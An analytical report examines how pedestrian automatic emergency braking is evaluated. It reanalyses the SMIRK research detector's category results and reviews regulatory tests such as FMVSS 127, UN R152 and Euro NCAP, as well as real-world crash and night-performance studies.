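All the images come from a straight country road in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. Eight pedestrians each go through the same 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the pedestrian crosses the road from either side, at one of four speeds (1 to 4 metres per second), seven angles and ten distances (10 to 100 metres). In the other 56, the pedestrian walks or runs along the road. Five plain shapes also cross the road in 20 scenarios each, at 4 metres per second and at a right angle. The car carrying the camera stands still throughout.

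| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes | Images | Images without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Two men, one woman | Cylinder | Not comparable | About 2% |
| Internal test | One man, one woman | Sphere, cone | 139,526 | 4,387 (3.1%) |
| Verification | Male construction worker, businesswoman, child | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 | 6,172 (3.0%) |

No pedestrian or shape appears in more than one set, so the detector cannot do well in a test just by memorizing figures from training. Engineers who had no part in developing the model led the verification.

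SMIRK filters out unfamiliar objects with the network described earlier, which compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. Borg and colleagues first gave the network the whole image, but a cone fills so little of it that the background hid the difference. They now cut out the area around the detection and stretch it to a standard shape. SMIRK applies the filter only to objects at least 10 metres away, because at closer range the filter could not reliably tell cylinders from people. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach.

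*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early design in which SMIRK would ask the driver to take over if the filter flagged an image as too unfamiliar. This was meant to protect against missed pedestrians. In the 2022 version, SMIRK does not brake when the filter rejects a detection. This protects against false activations, but SMIRK misses every pedestrian the filter rejects.

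### What the requirements would permit

Four of SMIRK's six performance requirements limit detection errors. The table shows the results for the detector alone and with the filter.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal: detector | Internal: with filter | Verification: detector | Verification: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
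| Misses within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two require SMIRK to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and to process at least ten images a second. Its largest location error was 12.8 centimetres, and it easily met the speed requirement.

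Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and filter together meet every requirement, but the result in the last row of the table fails one of them. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain at most one miss, so only 1% may contain more. In verification, 2.3% did. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because they apply a limit of 3% when reporting the results.

The score for the 93% requirement is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including those with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.1% in the internal test. The requirement allowed the system to miss about 3.2% of pedestrians within 80 metres, and that share would change in a test with a different proportion of empty images.

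A 7% limit on misses within 50 metres would have allowed 4,329 in the internal test, 25 times as many as the detector made. Each of the three pedestrians in the verification data appears in about a third of the images, so the system could miss one of them in over a fifth of that pedestrian's images within 50 metres and still pass. The limit on false positives is also lenient, allowing 105 in the internal test. Only about 700 of the images within 80 metres come from scenarios with a shape, so the system could mistake a shape for a pedestrian in 15% of them and still pass.

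The rule about five-image runs is the most useful of the four because it distinguishes scattered misses from consecutive ones. As written, it would still allow a system to miss about one pedestrian in 100 throughout the approach, if all approaches were equally long.

None of these limits is derived from an acceptable number of collisions. The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety arguments for machine learning, although the developers checked that it was workable for SMIRK. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses this gap with a kind of contract, in which a trained model must reach a stated performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

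### When a detected pedestrian counts as a false positive

Borg and colleagues judge each detection by comparing the detector's box with the true box around the pedestrian. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union (IoU). A detection counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. If the detector's box has the right width but covers only the top 40% of the true box, the IoU is 0.4 and the detection counts as a false positive.

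A miss is defined as an image with a pedestrian and no predicted box, but the published counts suggest that a badly placed box counts as both a miss and a false positive. For example, one category has 778 images, all with a pedestrian, and its 609 correct detections and 169 misses account for all of them. The category also has 16 false positives, so the detector may have found the pedestrian in up to 16 of the 169 "missed" images.

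### The internal test recalculated

SMIRK's nine categories are the whole dataset, two distances, two speeds, partly visible pedestrians, men, women and children. "Partly visible" means that the box touches the edge of the image, usually because the pedestrian is entering or leaving the camera's view. This table gives the misses as a share of the images that contain a pedestrian. (The "far" category has no upper limit on paper, but the counts show that it stops at 80 metres.)

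| Category | Internal: pedestrian images | Missed by detector | Missed with filter | Verification: pedestrian images | Missed by detector | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135,139 | 191 (0.14%) | 212 (0.16%) | 202,712 | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Near (under 50 m) | 57,946 | 172 (0.30%) | 193 (0.33%) | 86,856 | 165 (0.19%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Far (50 m or more) | 43,547 | 0 | 0 | 65,330 | 45 (0.07%) | 45 (0.07%) |
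| Running (3 m/s or more) | 37,852 | 48 (0.13%) | 69 (0.18%) | 56,846 | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking (under 3 m/s) | 97,287 | 143 (0.15%) | 143 (0.15%) | 145,866 | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Partly visible | 778 | 169 (21.7%) | 185 (23.8%) | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |
| Men | 67,569 | 99 (0.15%) | 109 (0.16%) | 67,609 | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Women | 67,570 | 91 (0.13%) | 102 (0.15%) | 67,569 | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
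| Children | – | – | – | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

In the internal test, the detector's overall recall was 99.86%. Of its 191 misses, 173 were within 50 metres (the published figures are slightly inconsistent, and the category counts give 172), and its miss rate there was about 13 times as high as farther away. This reverses the usual pattern, in which distant pedestrians are harder to detect.

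The images in the "partly visible" row account for 169 of the 191 misses, although these 778 images make up only 0.6% of the images with a pedestrian. In all the others, the detector missed 22 pedestrians, or 0.016%. The camera's 45-degree view extends about 4 metres to each side at a distance of 10 metres and 21 metres at 50 metres, so nearby pedestrians are more likely to touch the edge of the image. The detector seems to miss them because the edge cuts them off, not because they are close.

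Pedestrians at the edge of the image can matter for braking. If a car and a pedestrian both move steadily towards a collision, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the car. Someone running across the road at 4 metres per second, on course to collide with a car doing 35 km/h, would stay at the edge of SMIRK's view for the whole approach. If the car were slower, the runner would be outside the camera's view until just before the collision.

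The detector produced 711 false positives in the internal test, or 0.5% of all images. But 96.9% of the images contain a pedestrian, which leaves little opportunity for a false positive. If all 711 were in the 4,387 images without a pedestrian, the rate for those images would be 16%.

The category counts show that even this figure is too low. The running and walking categories together cover every image from the pedestrian scenarios, including those with the pedestrian out of view, and contain only 23 false positives in 138,526 images. The other 688 false positives must come from the remaining 1,000 images, which belong to the scenarios with a sphere or a cone. Without the filter, the detector therefore reported a pedestrian in 69% of those images. The same calculation for the cubes and pyramids in the verification data gives 46%.

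The filter removed 691 of the 711 false positives in the internal test, including all 688 from the shapes, and added only 21 misses.

### A construction worker rejected by the filter

In the verification data, the filter again removed every false positive caused by a shape, but this time it added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them. He is the only man in that data, so he makes up the whole "men" category.

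All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about a third (29,000) of the 87,000 images of pedestrians within 50 metres. With the filter, SMIRK missed him in 2,600 images, nearly all within that distance. Its miss rate for him there was therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit, while the average for all three pedestrians was 3.4%. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

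The likely reason is that the filter learned what people look like from two men and one woman in ordinary clothes. Such a filter cannot easily tell a person dressed differently from an object. The men's miss rate does not apply to men in general, because the man in the internal test, who wore business-casual clothes, was missed in only 0.16% of images.

Borg and colleagues examined one category more closely, choosing children as the "most troublesome". The detector missed the child in 24% of images beyond 80 metres, where the child is only a few pixels high, but those distances are outside the requirements. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in fewer than 1% of images, even with the filter. Children had the highest overall miss rate of the three groups, but for nearby pedestrians, whom the car may have to brake for soon, the worker was a much bigger problem.

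### The 38 driving scenarios

The developers also tested the complete system in a moving car, because tests on stored images cannot replace this. They defined 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a shape instead. They then repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

| | Scenarios | SMIRK braked | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a collision course | 25 | 25 | 2 |
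| Shape on a collision course | 13 | 0 | Not relevant |

All the repeated scenarios also passed. A scenario with a pedestrian passed if SMIRK started to brake, so the two collisions in the table count as passes. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99.

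The second collision needs an explanation, because if the car had started to brake after 0.2 seconds, at only 5 m/s², it would have slowed to about 11 m/s before the impact. The developers recorded when the radar triggered and when braking began, but the results table in their paper gives only the delay between the two. That delay was zero, but the radar could still have triggered late.

It was also the only scenario in which a pedestrian came straight towards the car. Borg and colleagues aimed for pairwise coverage, but 25 scenarios cannot cover the 30 combinations of six pedestrians and five directions. A head-on approach with each of the other five pedestrians would have shown whether the problem was specific to this case.

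The scenarios also omit an important kind of release decision, because every pedestrian is on a collision course. None waits beside the road or crosses well before the car arrives. A system that braked for every pedestrian it recognised, wherever that person was going, could pass all 38 scenarios.

### How well the categories fit the braking decision

Borg and colleagues chose their categories for technical reasons and fairness. The braking decision mattered less, and only the two distance categories reflect it, and only partly. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car needs 25 to 42 metres to stop, so every pedestrian it must brake for immediately is in the near category. But at 30 km/h, the time to collision with a stationary pedestrian 50 metres away is 6 seconds, and SMIRK would not yet check the camera image.

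The requirements apply only to objects with a time to collision (TTC) below 4 seconds. The image tests could not include this condition because the car was stationary and so had no TTC.

The speed categories mainly test whether the detector handles different postures. Tests on the "partly visible" category exposed a weakness, but the category mixes pedestrians about to enter the car's path with those who have already left it, and missing a pedestrian matters much more in the first group.

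The categories for men, women and children address a real concern, because the studies described earlier found higher miss rates for children. The developers based the mix of pedestrians partly on Swedish traffic deaths, then increased the share of women. But each of these categories contains only one human figure in each test set. Nearly 70,000 images of one woman can show how well the detector recognises her from many angles, but they are weak evidence of how well it recognises other women.

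The largest gap is the lack of a separate category for the shapes. They appear only in the overall results, so readers have to work out their false positive rate by subtraction. A separate row would have shown at once that the detector depended almost entirely on the filter to reject the shapes.

The five shapes are also a narrow test of false activation. Only four were new to the detector, since the cylinder was used in training. All five are grey and have the same simple radar signature. The good results show that the filter can reject plain geometric objects at least 10 metres away, but not that it would reject a road sign, an animal or a bag. They also do not show whether SMIRK would brake for a real pedestrian who is safely outside the car's path.

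Some existing scenarios could help answer this last question. In 56 scenarios per figure, the pedestrian moves along the road at a fixed distance of 0 to 3 metres from its centre. If a car drove down the middle, a pedestrian at 0 metres would be in its path and one at 2 metres would be roughly a metre outside it. Repeating these scenarios with a moving car would give SMIRK similar cases on both sides of the braking boundary.

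### The developers' lessons and later work

Borg and colleagues identify the lack of variety in the images without pedestrians as a main limitation. Real roads contain many things that a detector might mistake for a person, but the simulator contains only what someone adds to it. They found that the detector could not learn to distinguish people from shapes without some images of cylinders in its training data. Even with them, it had great difficulty with the other shapes.

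The SMIRK team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the error counts meant, because members found it hard to accept that a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. They recommend training the whole team on this, and they use the term "ghost braking" only for wrong decisions by the complete system.

Borg and colleagues chose between versions of the model using average precision at an IoU of 0.5 because it is easy to explain, but they note that a score could also take fairness into account. Average precision can hide differences between categories. In the internal test, it was 0.995 for both near and far pedestrians, although the detector missed 172 near pedestrians and no far ones.

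The industrial partners worried about legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The team also struggled to find an organisation willing to store the images permanently, until AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, agreed. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* calls the safety case and its evidence "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". That claim is too strong, given the results for five-image runs and for the construction worker, but anyone can check it only because the developers published so much.

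Standards and safety arguments have developed since then. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the newer standard to an object detector in a car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites SMIRK, covers safety arguments for models that turn images and language directly into driving actions.

In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) extend the SMIRK images because scenes with a single pedestrian do not represent a city junction. Their dataset, MoreSMIRK, has 104 sequences with up to three pedestrians crossing from each side. Eight have pedestrians from one side only, and the other 96 combine four groupings on each side with six delays. Groups are useful because, as Gu and colleagues note, YOLO is relatively weak at separating people who are close together.

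The study uses the MoreSMIRK sequences to recognise similar crossings in real video and does not test braking. Every pedestrian in MoreSMIRK crosses the road, so a test of release decisions would need new scenarios with pedestrians who stop at the kerb or turn back.

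## What tests of cars on sale show when results are split

SMIRK's developers published their results by category, but carmakers rarely do. Public evidence about cars on sale comes from official tests, crash records and drivers' complaints. These show how the whole car behaved and seldom show what its camera software detected.

### The tests in US Standard No. 127

NHTSA's 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which covers new cars, vans and pickups weighing up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds) when loaded. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets separate tests for vehicles ahead, pedestrians and false activations. Automatic braking must work at 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians, but the track tests cover narrower speed ranges.

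These are the tests with a vehicle ahead, all in daylight:

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed, no driver braking | Test car's speed, with driver braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Driving 12–40 m ahead at the test car's speed, then braking at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the last column, the tester presses the brake pedal one second after the car's warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and the system has to add the rest of the braking needed.

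The pedestrian tests use dummies. The percentage in the table shows where the car's front would hit the dummy if the car didn't brake, measured across the car's width starting at the side the dummy comes from.

| Dummy | Dummy's speed | Test car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, 25% | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right, 50% | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
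| Adult crossing from the left, 50% | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars, 50% | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the path, 25% | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walking away from the car, 25% | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |

To pass any of these tests, the car must warn the driver and avoid all contact, so even a touch at walking pace is a failure. (With adaptive cruise control on, a car approaching another vehicle doesn't have to give the warning.)

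The two false activation tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h, with and without driver braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g to the driver's braking, so it can brake gently for the plate and still pass.

The test with the child behind the parked cars is probably the hardest for a camera. From the prescribed positions, the child comes into view about 1.7 seconds before a collision. A car doing 50 km/h is then 23 metres away and needs 13.5 metres to stop at 9 m/s², which leaves about 0.7 seconds to recognise the child and start braking. If the car could brake at only 5 m/s², it would have almost no time to do this, but the standard requires a dry surface with good grip and excludes rain, fog and driving towards a low sun.

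### Near-boundary cases in the standard

The ten near-boundary categories described earlier show where the standard's tests are concentrated. This table assumes a car 1.8 metres wide and treats the pedestrian as a point.

| Pair | Apply tests | Release tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | Steel plate |
| Visibility | Child behind parked cars, adults in the dark | None |
| Motion | Vehicle ahead that brakes | None |
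| Timing | Adult from the left, adult from the right at 25% | None |
| Position | None | None |

The two timing tests qualify as near-boundary cases because a small delay would prevent the collision. At 25%, the adult from the right has walked only 45 centimetres into the car's path, which takes 0.3 seconds. The gap between the stationary cars doesn't qualify on position, because it leaves about 1.35 metres on each side, far more than the 30-centimetre limit.

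The standard therefore tests for misses much more thoroughly than for false activations. Neither release test includes a pedestrian or takes place at night. As with SMIRK's 38 scenarios, a car could pass every test even if it braked for everyone it recognised, including people waiting at the kerb. A pedestrian test would detect brakes that release too early, because the car would hit the dummy. But the run ends once the car has stopped or the crossing dummy has left its path, so the test doesn't check whether the brakes then release.

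The pass condition is strict, but a few runs cannot show how reliable a system is. There are 12 combinations of pedestrian scenario and lighting. A car with a 5% chance of failing each one would still have a 54% chance of passing all 12 if each were run once.

### UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, is less demanding. Its tests use vehicles ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h and a child dummy that crosses the road in front of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h. Later versions add cyclists. The tests take place in daylight. Above about 40 km/h, the regulation allows a collision at reduced speed. It also allows failures in up to 10% of the car and pedestrian runs. It checks for false activations mainly by assessing the manufacturer's safety documentation, which must cover a list of example situations.

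Euro NCAP is the European consumer testing programme, not a legal requirement. It covers more types of encounter than either regulation, including pedestrians at night, motorcyclists, and people crossing a side street as the car turns into it. A car that slows down but still collides can earn some of the points. Most of Euro NCAP's tests are also apply cases.

A star rating combines the results again. Under the 2026 protocols, a car gets a percentage score for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each star level requires a minimum score in every stage, so a strong body shell cannot make up for poor braking. But good results can offset bad ones within a stage. As an invented example, suppose that pedestrians in the dark account for 5% of the crash avoidance points and the minimum is 70%. A car that earns none of those points but 80% of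 the rest scores 76% and passes. A buyer who cares about night driving therefore needs the individual test results.

### The proposed delay to 2031

The US standard's compliance date is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers and for companies that complete or alter vehicles. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to delay these dates by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date remains law unless NHTSA issues a final rule.

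NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It argues that more time will let manufacturers make the systems reliable before they become compulsory. It is also asking for data on false activations and on whether the requirements are practicable, so the final rule could change more than the date. The standard's future was already in doubt in April, when Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form it would take effect.

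In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), consumer, medical and insurance groups call the delay unnecessary and oppose any weakening of the requirements. They find the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to speed up deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. They add that the original rule gave the industry more than five years to comply, and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB.

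The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the standard, because "some form" can include very limited systems. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, describes the pledge's minimum requirement in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in either a 12 mph or a 25 mph test, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph (40 to 24 km/h) and then hit the vehicle ahead would therefore qualify, whereas the standard requires the car to avoid any contact from 80 km/h. IIHS adds that many current systems do much better than the pledge required.

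Supporters and opponents of delaying the 2029 deadline can cite the same test results. Poor performance in low light makes the deadline harder to meet, but a delay would postpone the requirement in the conditions where current systems perform worst.

### A benefit that disappears on unlit roads

The clearest example of a split result from real traffic is an IIHS study of pedestrian crashes, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022). Cicchino compared cars of the same models with and without optional pedestrian braking, using both the number of pedestrian crashes per year of insurance and the number relative to a type of crash that the system should not affect. With the system, the risk was 25% to 27% lower for all pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% lower for those with injuries.

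The data included nearly 1,500 crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020. About 650 of the crash records had enough detail to split the results, which appear in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022):

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, without street lights | None |
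| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

"None" is uncertain, because each of these groups contains only part of the 650 crashes. Cicchino reports no evidence of a benefit, so a small one is still possible. The comparison also depends on drivers who bought the option being similar to those who did not. Cicchino adjusted for driver age, gender and headlight quality, among other things, but buyers may also differ in how carefully they drive. That difference would probably affect the results both by day and by night, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

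The overall benefit of 27% depends on the share of crashes that happen on unlit roads at night. If the benefit is about 32% where there is light and zero on those roads, they must account for roughly a sixth of all the crashes. But they account for more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). At that share, the same braking system would prevent at most about 21% of fatal pedestrian crashes, even if it were as effective at preventing them as at preventing milder ones.

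Track tests around the same time also showed weaker performance in the dark. When IIHS ran its daytime pedestrian test at night on eight small SUVs, those with the top daytime rating generally dropped one level with high beams and two with low beams. Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that, in tests by the motoring association AAA, the latest systems still failed to detect an adult dummy about 40% of the time after dark.

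### Reflective clothing

Pedestrians are often advised to wear something reflective at night so that drivers can see them. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether this also helps automatic emergency braking. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints and limbs. The strips make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise. The crosswalk lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

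The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials, but no car's own rate was close to that. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. This table shows the percentage by which each car cut its speed before reaching the dummy. A cut of less than 100% means the car hit it.

| Clothing and lighting | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 lux, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
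| Black, 0 lux, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux, low beams | Some | 84% | 100% |
| White, 20 lux, low beams | Over 40% | About 34% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 0–20 lux, low beams | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, 0–20 lux, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

The Mazda almost stopped for a dummy dressed in black under good street lighting, reaching it at about 6 km/h. With strips added to the same clothes, the car did not slow down. The jacket helped the Mazda at 0 lux but stopped the Honda from responding under street lights. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. They are concerned about road workers and emergency crews, whose clothing has similar strips. That clothing also has bright fluorescent material between the strips, which might make the body easier to recognise,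 but Kidd and Spivey did not test clothing of this kind.

The study is small, with at most three trials for each combination of scenario, lighting and clothing. The testers usually stopped after two if the car clearly braked or clearly did not. But the Mazda responded differently to strips and plain black clothes at every level of street lighting, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

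These cases belong to the "identity, apply" category, which Standard No. 127 does not test. Testing organisations use dummies with a prescribed appearance, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design systems that recognise little else. They recommend varying the dummies' clothing.

### Vehicle braking and pedestrian braking in crash data

The largest crash studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (January 2025) reported that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49%, while pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. The 9% figure includes crashes with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November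 2025), split the same data by severity.

The data cover 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police reports from 16 states. Nobody knows how far each of these cars drove, so PARTS uses a control group of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. AEB should not affect how often this happens. If A is the number of crashes that the system should prevent and B is the number of control crashes, the basic calculation is

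effectiveness = 1 − (A/B with the system) / (A/B without it)

If cars with AEB have 500 frontal crashes and 1,000 control crashes, while cars without it have 1,000 of each, AEB's effectiveness is 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. PARTS also adjusts for driver age, weather, light, vehicle type and other factors.

| Worst injury in the crash | Vehicle AEB (95% interval) | Pedestrian AEB (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
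| Any level | 49.1% (48.5–49.7%) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2%) |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8%) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3%) |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% (36.2–46.9%) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8%) |

(For pedestrian AEB, "any level" leaves out crashes without a reported injury, because police records miss many of them.)

A combined figure would almost completely hide the difference between the rear-end and pedestrian results. Among cars without the relevant system, the data contain 467,498 rear-end crashes and 13,047 pedestrian crashes. Weighting the two results by these counts gives a combined reduction of about 48%, and it would still be about 48% if pedestrian AEB had no effect. For serious and fatal crashes, the counts are nearly equal (4,680 and 4,223), and the combined reduction is about 27%. These combined figures are rough because the two comparison groups differ.

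The choice of control crashes may overstate AEB's benefit. If a car brakes needlessly and another vehicle hits it from behind, the crash adds to B, so a harm caused by AEB makes the system look more effective. If false activations increased such crashes by 5%, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be 46.6%, not 49.1%. PARTS defends the control group as the standard choice and cites mileage-based comparisons that support it. The error is probably small.

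PARTS's figure for pedestrian braking is much lower than Cicchino's 25% to 27%, and the top of its interval is only 13.2%. This may be partly because Cicchino compared cars of the same model, while PARTS compared many models and had few newer cars without the system. PARTS also included cyclists and other non-pedestrians, and it subtracted an estimate of the general safety advantage of newer cars. Both studies found that pedestrian braking helps, but its average benefit is still uncertain.

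The newer PARTS study also found no sign that the benefit of pedestrian braking depends on light. This doesn't contradict Cicchino, because PARTS used a cautious statistical test and says it may have had too few crashes to find a difference. For rear-end crashes, where PARTS had far more data, the benefit did vary with light, weather and road surface.

### Investigations of needless braking

Crash studies miss most false activations, because most false activations don't end in a crash. The main public evidence is drivers' complaints. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected deceleration in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. It closed the investigation on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

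The agency had two main grounds. First, reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Second, the demonstrated hazard was low because the cars held their lane position and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision.

NHTSA's second reason was that the braking posed little danger, which it could conclude without finding that the braking was justified. The 0.25 g limit in Standard No. 127 follows similar reasoning. A tester who counts every needless activation as an error could therefore report a high false activation rate for a car that NHTSA considers safe enough.

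Complaints are also a poor basis for estimating how often cars brake needlessly. If each of the 695,000 cars drove 20,000 kilometres in 2025, there was one report for every 730 million kilometres. But most drivers will not report a brief, harmless slowdown to the government. If only one event in 1,000 was reported, the cars braked needlessly once every 730,000 kilometres. Reports may also decline because drivers get used to the behaviour or stop bothering to complain, although a fall from 300 to 19 is probably too large for that to explain fully.

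The fall in reports also does not show whether misses increased, as they could have if the updates simply made the system slower to brake. To find out, NHTSA would need results from the same software versions in encounters that required braking. It would also need to know which function slowed the car, because adaptive cruise control brakes too.

### How much of this is due to the camera model

A car can fail to stop for a pedestrian because its trained model didn't recognise her, its headlights were too weak, its rules triggered braking too late or its tyres had too little grip. Most of the results above don't separate these causes.

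Weak results in some categories may have little to do with recognition. IIHS found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, but some systems may not be designed to respond at those speeds. Even the future US standard requires pedestrian braking only up to 45 mph (73 km/h). When a car turns, the pedestrian may be outside the camera's view until late, and the software has to predict a curved path. The gap between 49% and 9% in the PARTS data is also partly physical, because a driver usually approaches the vehicle ahead with seconds to spare, while a pedestrian can step out when it is too late to stop.

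Drivers also contribute to the 49%, because every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, and the figure includes crashes that drivers avoided by reacting to it. The figure also covers cars whose owners had switched the system off. PARTS also found that the benefit was about 4% greater for every 1,000 pounds (454 kg) less that the car weighed. Lighter cars differ from heavier ones in other ways, but a difference in recognition is unlikely to explain this pattern.

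Sensor type only partly explains how well the cars performed. In IIHS's night tests, the two best cars combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras. The one car with only radar performed the same by day and night, but it was the worst by day. Headlight ratings didn't explain the results any better, since the two cars that performed worst with low beams both had headlights that IIHS rated "good".

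The clothing tests come closest to isolating perception. In the Mazda's trials at 20 lux, the brakes, tyres, speed and street lighting were the same whether or not the dummy wore strips, so the difference between slowing by 84% and not slowing at all must come from how the system sensed and interpreted the dummy. The trained model may still not be the cause. The strips may have overexposed part of the camera image, or the model may have found the person with a confidence score just below the threshold.

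A carmaker could find out which part failed by saving the camera images from each trial along with the model's boxes and scores, the radar tracks and the brake commands. If the images are clear but the model draws no box, the model is at fault. If it draws a box with a high score and the car still does not brake, engineers should look at the later rules or the brakes.
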